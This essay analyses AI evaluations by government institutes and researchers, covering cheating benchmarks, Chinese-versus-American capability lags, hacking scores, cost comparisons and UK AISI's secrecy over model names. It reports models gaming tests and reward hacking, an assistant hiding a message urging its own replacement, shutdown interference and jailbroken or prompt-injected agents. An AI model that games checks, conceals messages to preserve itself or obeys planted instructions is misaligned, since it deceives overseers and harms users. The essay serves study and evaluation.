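Tests outside government also disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend on long programming tasks. It measured how much worse a model's program did on hidden tests than on the tests the model could see, and the gap was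 smaller for stronger models. Results from 21 text-based games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) suggest that a model's rate of cheating in one setting does not predict its rate in another, which may partly explain the disagreement.

The tester's instructions can matter more than the choice of model. On one set of tasks, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by changing the prompt. On another, they let models stop and ask for human help, which cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Since the same change affects companies' models so differently, a tester could unintentionally narrow or widen the gap between them.

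### How 23 models respond to changes in a test

One way to avoid relying on a single rate is to change the test and see how each model's behavior changes. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a paper by UK AISI researchers, does this with 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. It uses 11 simulated situations in which a model could do something people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive could hide a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant.

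They varied 12 features of these situations independently. Some should matter to a model that is pursuing a goal, such as whether its goal conflicts with what people want, or whether the action would actually work. Others should matter less, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant material in the files. They then collected 628,653 samples and estimated how much each feature changed the odds of unsanctioned behavior:

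odds = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b sets the starting odds for a given model in a given situation, and each c is the effect of one feature.

Testers study how a rate changes between conditions because a single low rate can have several explanations. A model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown may have little tendency to preserve itself, or it may avoid interfering with any process that people have set up. Testers can better distinguish these explanations by checking whether the model interferes more when doing so would prevent the shutdown.

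The companies' models differed most clearly in how they responded to irrelevant material. Adding more of it made Anthropic's models more likely to misbehave and Meta's less likely. Google's models hardly changed, and OpenAI's gave mixed results. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the effect varies with model family rather than capability, which is the kind of pattern we would expect if UK AISI's argument about training is right.

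The sample only partly supports that conclusion. The researchers sorted the models into four groups by capability, and all three Meta models fell into the lowest group, so the effect in those models could be common to weaker models in general. All three Google models were in the second group. The better comparison is between Anthropic, whose models appear in three groups, and OpenAI, whose models appear in all four.

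The same problem affects the apparent trend with capability, which may partly reflect a habit of one company's models. More capable models reacted more strongly to a conflict between their goals and people's wishes. But Claude models make up seven of the 12 models in the two most capable groups and only one of the 11 in the other two, and the three Claude 4.5 models reacted most strongly. The effect was especially large in one situation, in which a user asked for an email about an urgent purchase. The Claude models often asked the user for clarification before sending it, which may be reasonable.

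The researchers took some care to treat companies fairly. They had to adjust the situations until models misbehaved often enough to study, and they tested each adjustment on randomly chosen models to avoid designing situations that would catch one model in particular. They still regard their findings about differences between models as inconclusive, because the models varied too much in capability, in training, and in how often they seemed aware of being tested.

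### What one developer could find alone

The most direct way to study the effects of training is to train the same starting model in two ways. A developer can do this without help from its rivals, and outsiders can sometimes do something similar when a company publishes enough models.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares two DeepSeek models that share a design and initial training. In later training, DeepSeek-V3 mostly imitated good examples, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as a correct answer. Thaman gave both models the same office-style computing tasks, with opportunities to cut corners, such as copying answers from a file left in a nearby folder. V3 exploited these opportunities in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The confidence intervals are far apart, and the gap appeared in all four types of task.

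This comparison is better evidence that training matters than UK AISI's five cheating rates, because it rules out differences in initial training, which no comparison between companies can do. It is still imperfect, because all of the later training differed between the two models and R1-Zero also completed slightly more tasks.

A single pair can't show whether the same thing happens elsewhere. For that, Thaman turned to the other companies and sorted their models by how heavily they seemed to rely on reinforcement learning for reasoning. The models that relied on it more also cut corners more at every company:

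| Developer | Less reliance | More reliance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3: 0.6% | R1-Zero: 13.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 0.9% | o3: 11.8% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 4.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 0.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 3.9% |

The sorting requires some guesswork, since only DeepSeek had published enough for Thaman to verify how it trained its models. But comparing several companies helps test whether capability explains the corner-cutting. At Google, the model that cut more corners was the more capable of the two, completing 83% of tasks against 76%. At Anthropic, the model that cut more corners was slightly less capable, at 84% against 86%. If capability alone explained the difference, greater capability would have to increase corner-cutting at Google and reduce it at Anthropic.

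Thaman's results also include two rival models that were more closely matched than those UK AISI compared. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and o3 completed 87.9%, but Thaman detected no corner-cutting by Opus 4.5 and found it in 11.8% of cases for o3. A gap that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Opus 4.5 came out about seven months after o3, so some of the difference may reflect industry-wide progress in that time.

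A developer's own experiments are also limited because the same training can affect different starting models differently. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained three small models from Alibaba's Qwen family in the same way, in an environment where cheating was possible. All three then cheated more on a separate programming test, but by quite different amounts. One model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. A company that finds a training method harmless for its own model can't assume it will be harmless for a competitor's.

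The different kinds of comparison can be set out by what they hold constant and who can make them:

| Comparison | What it holds roughly constant | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| One model on several kinds of harmful request | The model | One developer, or any tester with access |
| Two generations of one company's models | The company | One developer, or any tester with access |
| One starting model with two kinds of later training | Design and initial training | One developer; outsiders if the company releases both models |
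| Rivals' models of similar age and capability | Date and capability | A tester with several companies' models |
| The same change in training at several companies | The type of training | A tester with several companies' models and some knowledge of how each company trained them |

The last comparison in the table would be the most informative but is the hardest to make. Developers know how they trained their own models but can't run their rivals' unreleased ones. Government institutes can test models from several companies, often without knowing much about how they were trained. As a trusted intermediary, an institute could ask developers for that information in confidence.

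UK AISI could start with safeguards, where its case is already fairly strong. Before testing a model, it could record which protections the developer says it has built and how much work went into them. It could then check across companies whether those records predict how long experts take to break the safeguards. Making the records before testing would avoid the risk of judging a company's effort by its test results. The institute could publish the overall relationship without revealing any one company's methods.

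## Checking developers' claims and measuring who leads

Companies usually publish benchmark scores when they release a model. They choose the benchmarks and run the tests themselves, so the scores tend to show the model at its best. An institute that has already tested rival models can give the new one the same tasks and check whether it performs as well as those models.

CAISI did this in April 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, and published its results on 1 May. According to DeepSeek, the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

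### Where DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
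| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Three contests | School and student mathematics | 96–97% | 92–95% | 96–100% |

DeepSeek's claim holds up on much of this list. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests, and came within a point of it on GPQA. It was five points behind on SWE-Bench Verified and 14 to 17 points behind on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Those last three tests account for most of the disagreement between "two months behind" and "eight months behind".

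One possible reason is that the easier tests can't separate these models. All three scored above 90% on the mathematics contests, so a weaker model could match a stronger one there. V4 Pro's training data may also have included some of the public questions, or the model may be worse at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles. CAISI's results are consistent with all three explanations. In each case, DeepSeek could have reported its scores honestly and still given a flattering picture of V4 Pro, because it chose which scores to report.

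One objection to private tests is that DeepSeek can't inspect or rerun them, so it can't contest the results. But of the three tests with large gaps, only PortBench is both private and CAISI's own. The ARC Prize Foundation, a separate body, maintains the ARC-AGI-2 questions, and CAISI built its hacking benchmark from puzzles on a public platform. Chinese models don't always trail on private tests, either. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) describes a private cybersecurity test on which Z.ai's GLM 5.1 beat Opus 4.6. Lebovic was responding to a White House memo that said models trained by copying American ones perform comparably only on "select benchmarks".

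CAISI has two replies to the charge that it rigged the tests. It committed to its benchmark suite in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA. But CAISI had known since September 2025 that DeepSeek's models were weakest at software and hacking, so it could still have chosen a suite that favors American models before committing to it. Reproducing the GPQA score is only weak evidence that CAISI set up the agent tests properly, because those tests require the model to use tools over many steps and depend on other settings that could be wrong.

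CAISI also notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets, so its scores aren't directly comparable with a developer's figures.

### From a score to a lag in months

CAISI gets from test results to a number of months in five steps:

1. It uses item response theory to put every model on one scale of ability.
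2. It plots each model's score against its release date.
3. For each country, it picks out the models that scored higher than every earlier model from that country.
4. It draws a straight line through each country's record-setters.
5. It measures how far apart the two lines are in time.

For a single model, the same idea can be written as

lag = (US line on the model's release date − the model's score) / points the US line gains per month

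If the trend line for American models is at 1,100 points and rising by 40 points a month, a Chinese model released that day with 780 points is 320 points, or eight months, behind. A rougher method is to find the earlier American model with the closest score and count the months between the two releases. CAISI used both methods for V4 Pro and got about eight months each time.

V4 Pro scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task where V4 Pro has a 50% chance of success, these scores imply about a 76% chance for Opus 4.6 and about 93% for GPT-5.5.

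The estimated lag depends far more on the choice of tests than on the margin of error in V4 Pro's score. DeepSeek's benchmarks gave a lag of two months and CAISI's gave eight, while the margin of 28 points either way might suggest an error of no more than a month. CAISI gives each of its five subjects equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning in the table, counts for as much as the three mathematics contests together.

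A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. If GPT-5 scored about 800 in August 2025, as CAISI's comparison implies, the best American score rose by about 200 points in the six months to Opus 4.6. It then rose by another 261 points between February and April 2026. A model 200 points behind would be six months behind at the first pace and about two months behind at the second. The lag in months can therefore shrink while the gap in ability grows, because the leader has sped up.

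Release dates also don't show how long a company kept a finished model before releasing it. If an American company keeps a model for three months and a Chinese company releases a comparable one immediately, the gap between the release dates understates the Chinese company's lag in technology by three months.

### The series of Chinese models

CAISI's first evaluation of this kind, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where NIST reported that the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

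In December 2025 CAISI published its results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but CAISI called it only a modest improvement on V3.1. The improvement was uneven. Kimi scored 50.5% on the hacking benchmark CVE-Bench, against 36.7% for V3.1, but both models scored 40% on Cybench, another hacking benchmark, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Kimi narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest. CAISI didn't estimate a lag from these results.

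#### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and said that the model's coding ability fell roughly between Anthropic's two newest Opus models, 4.7 and 4.8. It also called GLM-5.2 the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but rejected the comparison with Anthropic's models. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 60% for the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 was also 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on the public SWE-Bench Verified, so the disagreement doesn't depend on PortBench, which is private.

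CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. China's apparent lag therefore fell from eight months with V4 Pro to six. GLM-5.2's better hacking explains some of this progress, and changes to CAISI's tests may explain the rest. Between the two evaluations, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro did badly, and added a new hacking benchmark. On the seven benchmarks outside hacking that both Chinese models took, their scores were within about two points of each other. Because GLM-5.2 came out two months later, it ought to look further behind the frontier than V4 Pro did on those seven tests alone.

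Committing to a test suite in advance protects a single evaluation, but it doesn't help readers follow a trend across evaluations. For that, the institute needs to either use the same tests each time or recalculate the older models' lags on the new tests.

#### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint assessment a week later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) bases the model's overall hacking score on a single benchmark, ExploitBench. This benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack.

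Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

A score from one benchmark can mislead even if the testers measure it perfectly, as GLM-5.2's results from two weeks earlier show. Mythos Preview's odds of success were 4.9 times GLM-5.2's on ExploitBench but 2.9 times on the hacking puzzles. GPT-5.5's odds were 2.5 times GLM-5.2's on ExploitBench and 3.7 times on the puzzles. An institute that had only ExploitBench results would have overestimated Anthropic's lead over GLM-5.2 and underestimated OpenAI's.

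The published margins of error on ExploitBench may also be too small. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives standard errors of about one percentage point, which is surprisingly precise for 41 flaws. Each flaw has 16 scored stages, or 656 in all, and treating every stage in three runs as independent evidence would give errors of that size. But the stages are closely related, since a model that takes full control of a program has usually passed the easier stages. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's report and 24.4% in the joint one, a bigger difference than a one-point error would suggest.

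UK AISI and CAISI acknowledged the weakness. They called the assessment preliminary, gave Kimi K3's overall score a wider confidence interval than the other models' scores, and explained that the way they had to host the model limited which tests they could run. They also had evidence from "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

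Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. This proves that the model can do it, but its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company should be harder to attack. The security company Irregular found the same ranking on its own tasks. In its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model clearly improved on GLM-5.2 but solved nothing in the hardest set.

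The think tank CNAS wants the US Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release, according to 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of its report. CAISI took 22 days to complete its assessment of GLM-5.2 and published it nine days later (CAISI, 2026). The Kimi K3 assessment took a week, and its main score came from one benchmark. A three-day deadline would probably produce even less thorough assessments, unless CAISI got the model before release.

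#### GLM-5.3

NIST has since posted an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August. This time the company itself gave the warning. Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reports in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks, and that all of the gains came from later training of the same base model.

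Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 and published its findings on 30 October. It found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). So an outside check can also support a developer's claim, in this case one that Z.ai had some reason to exaggerate because a dangerous model is also an impressive one.

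### Which model costs less

CAISI's cost comparisons between DeepSeek and American models have had mixed results. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, based on one American reference model that cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. In May 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than an American reference model on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

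The result of a cost comparison depends largely on the reference model. For V4 Pro, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This is a reasonable comparison for a customer who wants the cheapest adequate model, and the two had similar overall scores (749 and 800). But because it leaves out expensive American models, it doesn't show how much cheaper V4 Pro is than the models many customers use.

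In July 2026, UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. CAISI and UK AISI could both be right, because they compared the same Chinese model with very different American ones.

Which model is cheaper also depends on the type of task. An agent rereads much of the same text at every step, and companies charge less for text they have recently processed. At the prices CAISI listed in May, 100 million tokens of such text would cost $1.45 with V4 Pro and $7.50 with GPT-5.4 mini, while 100 million tokens of new text would cost $174 with V4 Pro and $75 with GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, although customers pay for failed attempts too.

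### Results as national victories

Commerce Secretary Lutnick welcomed the September 2025 results, saying that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In July 2026, he used the Kimi K3 assessment to declare American dominance again.

CAISI's data support a narrower claim, that the best closed American models were well ahead of DeepSeek's. The data show little American dominance among open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves. In the table CAISI published that December, DeepSeek's V3.1 beat OpenAI's gpt-oss, the American open-weight model in the comparison, on six of eight benchmarks and lost only on the two hacking tests.

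The security tests support Lutnick's warning about foreign AI better than the capability scores do. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents based on it were also 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. But these findings don't apply to every Chinese model. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, though it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models.

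The safeguard comparison for GLM-5.2 is also limited because CAISI tested the American models with their external filters on and the Chinese models with none, as they would run for someone who downloaded the weights. CAISI did not test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own online services.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards among the center's tasks, which gives critics reason to be suspicious of its model comparisons. Even so, the center has published results unfavorable to American developers. It reported that V4 Pro was mostly cheaper than its closest American rival, and that a Chinese company had probably released the world's most capable open-weight model.

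Comparing results with another tester's is a better check for bias. UK AISI ran its own hacking tasks on GLM-5.2 and matched the model to Opus 4.6, as CAISI had. This check is not fully independent because the two institutes are close partners, but the British government has less to gain from an American lead. On the evidence so far, the exaggeration comes mostly from what officials say about the results.

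### Why estimates of the lag differ

AISI reported that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models on hacking by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The earlier range comes from internal tests of models released between January and September of that year, and the institute hasn't published those results in detail. The newer range comes from two kinds of test.

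The first was 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months before it. A limit that low could have hidden a larger gap, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. UK AISI checked for this by running its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, and the same pairs of models still performed about equally.

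The second was "The Last Ones", the simulated network that the institutes later used for Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. It treats results from the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

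| Model | Tester | Tests | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Its own selection | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Simulated network | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
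| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Four subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

V4 Pro's result on the simulated network doesn't fit UK AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. It did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading hacking models even when it was new, so V4 Pro must have been more than seven months behind on that test. The headline range describes GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time. That is the right model for judging what attackers could download, but its lag doesn't represent open-weight models in general.

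In this table, the lag is longer on extended tasks than on short ones. A long attack requires a model to succeed at many steps in a row, so small weaknesses add up. A model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time looks almost the same on single steps as one that succeeds 95% of the time, but over 32 steps the first finishes 72% of the time and the second 19%. UK AISI also didn't tune its setup for the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

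Other estimates mostly fall in the same region:

- UK AISI's December 2025 trends report put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, using outside data.
- Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, said five to seven months in June 2026, as Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reported.
- CNAS put China's lag at 3 to 12 months.
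- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a figure of up to nine months in late November.

The first two compare open models with closed ones, and the other two compare China with the United States. This makes little difference for now because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. But the lag between open and closed models would differ from the lag between China and the United States if an American company released a stronger open-weight model or a Chinese company kept its best model closed.

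The gap looks very different when measured as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between the two countries at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper, and its government has an interest in reporting a smaller gap, just as Lutnick's has an interest in reporting a longer lag.

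One model can trail another by a few percent on average and still be many months behind. In CAISI's May results, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by at most three points on the mathematics contests and by 39 on the hacking puzzles. An average that includes many nearly solved tests will show a small gap even if the models differ widely on the difficult ones. A single measurement of the lag also can't show whether it is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented the V4 Pro result as China losing ground, but CAISI's finding described only the size of the lag, about eight months.

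### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Testers can also use shared tests to check a company's warning about its own model. When a company says its new model is unusually good at hacking, testers can find out whether that is true and whether rivals' models are just as good.

In April 2026 UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and then OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On its hardest set of short hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today, which dates the GPT-5.5 report to 30 April. The difference is too small to rank either model first. Only eight of the 70 tasks that UK AISI used for open-weight models were at this expert level. Even if the other 26 tasks in the full set were too, making 34 in total, the gap would be less than one task.

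In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above what either estimate predicted, and AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend.

A second company's model achieved a result similar to Mythos Preview's within weeks, which makes a shared cause more likely. If only Mythos Preview had jumped ahead, the cause might have been peculiar to Anthropic, and controlling that one model would have been the most useful response. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI raised the possibility that hacking ability is a by-product of general gains in reasoning, coding and working independently. If so, other companies would reach the same level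 without trying to build a hacking tool, and one company holding back its model would gain defenders only a little time.

The two models were not equal in every respect. Both were near the limit of what UK AISI's short tasks could measure, which would make them look more alike. CAISI's July results give a wider view:

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57% | 41% |
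| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 66% | 71% |
| PortBench | 80% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 90% | 81% |

GPT-5.5's lead on the hacking puzzles could be due to chance, but Mythos Preview was clearly better at building working attacks from known flaws. In spring 2026, therefore, a rival had matched Anthropic's model at most kinds of hacking, but Anthropic kept a real lead in one of the most dangerous kinds.

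UK AISI had more trouble checking GPT-5.5's safeguards than its abilities. Digital Watch reports that OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem stopped the institute from verifying that the final version worked.

The arrival of a second model also matters for how soon attackers might get similar abilities without safeguards. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one should have matched the April models between August and November 2026. UK AISI cautioned against assuming this, because GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before the jump. As a rough test, if Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 more than doubles GLM-5.2's results holds on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 would score at least 43%. That would match GPT-5.5 about four months after its release, though GLM-5.3 could still be well short of Mythos Preview.

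## Why names and results were withheld

UK AISI set out its secrecy policy in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024), three months before it published results for its five color-coded models. It said it kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. It planned to publish only "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on information that was proprietary, sensitive or related to national security.

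Keeping the methods secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model on them. That reason doesn't justify withholding the developers' names, since knowing which company made the model called Green would not have helped anyone cheat on the next test.

The restrictions on results don't explain the colors well either. All five models were already in public use, so naming them would not have revealed a company's proprietary plans for an unreleased model. The institute didn't print answers that national security would be a good reason to withhold, such as those to questions about nerve agents, and a model's name reveals nothing about how to make a weapon. The remaining term, "sensitive", is undefined in the policy and could cover almost anything, including a result that would embarrass a company.

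In the May post, the AI Security Institute wrote only that "models are anonymised" and gave no reason. It may have been following habit, since it hadn't named the models behind the early findings in its February paper either. Readers can't tell, for example, which company should fix a model that gave different career advice depending on family wealth. When the institute asked it about a teenager interested in French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less affluent.

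### What officials have said since 2024

Later official statements give reasons for withholding results in general, but not for using colors in place of model names. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the institute couldn't release all its results because they "often contain sensitive material". The AI Security Institute says it can't publish all of its methods and research objectives because its work is sensitive.

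In January 2026 a parliamentarian pointed out that Google DeepMind had given UK AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it is testing or can access, citing "commercial and security sensitivities". Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026) records that Narayan gave much the same answer in February when asked whether the institute had assessed xAI's Grok before launch.

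These answers withheld more than the color labels did. In 2024 the public knew that a test had taken place and how each model did, whereas Narayan would not confirm whether the institute had tested a particular model. The government hasn't been consistent about this. By July 2026 Narayan was telling Parliament that the institute did get the leading models early.

Developers can sometimes announce the tests themselves. NIST (2025) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had published blog posts about security improvements they made after CAISI and UK AISI tested their systems. These posts are useful, and they name the company. But a company has more reason to write about a flaw it has fixed than about one it hasn't, and if the government won't comment, nobody else can supply what the company leaves out.

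### Contracts and confidentiality law

The institutes might be legally bound to keep some results secret. The agreements that governments have published don't settle the question.

DSIT is the department that UK AISI belongs to. Its *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises the institute "priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's frontier models. The memorandum runs for 36 months, is not legally binding, and contains nothing about who may publish test results. However, the two sides agreed that it would not affect "any existing or future binding agreements" between them, which leaves room for a separate contract with confidentiality terms, though the public doesn't know whether one exists.

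The American announcements are similar. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* covers the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI but gives no terms for publication or confidentiality. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI later extended the arrangement to three more companies.

The agreement between the two governments is a better clue. In the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI*, the British and American institutes promise to share information in line with national laws, regulations "and contracts". They apparently expected contracts with third parties, probably including AI companies, to sometimes limit what they could tell even each other.

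The most important terms of the testing agreements remain unknown. Outsiders can't tell whether a company may read a draft of the report, ask for changes, delay publication or refuse to be named. No reply to a freedom-of-information request about the agreements appears to be public.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives some guidance. It lets a public body withhold information if releasing it would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, or if withholding it is necessary to protect national security. In both cases the body must weigh secrecy against the public interest. Information that the body obtained from someone else in confidence has stronger protection if that person could sue over the disclosure.

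If a developer tells UK AISI in confidence when it will release a new model and how the model's filters work, the institute has a strong case for refusing to disclose that information. The case is weaker for a score that the institute's own staff produced by testing a public model, because nobody gave the institute that score and anyone with a customer account could have produced something similar. The developer could still argue that publication would hurt its sales, but the institute would have to weigh that against the public's interest in knowing which model answers dangerous questions.

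These exemptions only allow a public body to refuse a request; they don't stop it from publishing voluntarily. To block publication, a company would need a contract, a duty of confidence or some other law.

American law makes a similar distinction. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from outside sources. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the exemption covers information its owner keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. A promise of confidentiality can therefore strengthen the legal case for withholding information. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose certain business information without legal authority.

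Both countries' laws could require an institute to be discreet about an unreleased model, but they provide much weaker grounds for hiding the names of five public ones. Unless UK AISI had promised the companies anonymity, it was probably free to name the models and chose to use colors instead.

### Why the institute may have chosen colors

UK AISI has not explained this choice, so outsiders have to infer its reasons. The most obvious is that it depended on the companies' goodwill. In spring 2024 it was six months old, had no power to demand models, and wanted early access to the next generation. Publicly naming the company with the weakest safeguards could have strained those relationships from the start.

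Losing access is a real risk. Kelly counted two occasions within a month in 2026 when Anthropic didn't submit a model for testing. But neither the companies nor the press blamed anything the institute had published. By then the institute had named five OpenAI and Anthropic models in its study of cheating. Apart from the gap that autumn, it kept receiving models from both companies. This doesn't show that naming models was safe in 2024, when the institute was less established and easier for a company to ignore.

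The institute may also have wanted to avoid appearing to endorse a product. If it had identified Purple, which beat experts on some advanced biology questions, the model's developer could have used the result in its marketing. The British government also buys AI, so an official ranking could look like buying advice. The memorandum with Google DeepMind addresses the same concern by specifying that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in competition for contracts. In the May post, the AI Security Institute wrote that its work did not provide assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe". But a disclaimer can appear alongside a named result, so the institute could have addressed this concern without replacing the models' names with colors.

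Another possible motive was to avoid telling attackers which model was weakest. Green answered openly harmful questions more often than the other models tested, so knowing its name could have helped a criminal. But attackers could easily have identified the weakest model themselves, because there were only a few leading models in 2024 and anyone could put the same request to each of them in a few minutes.

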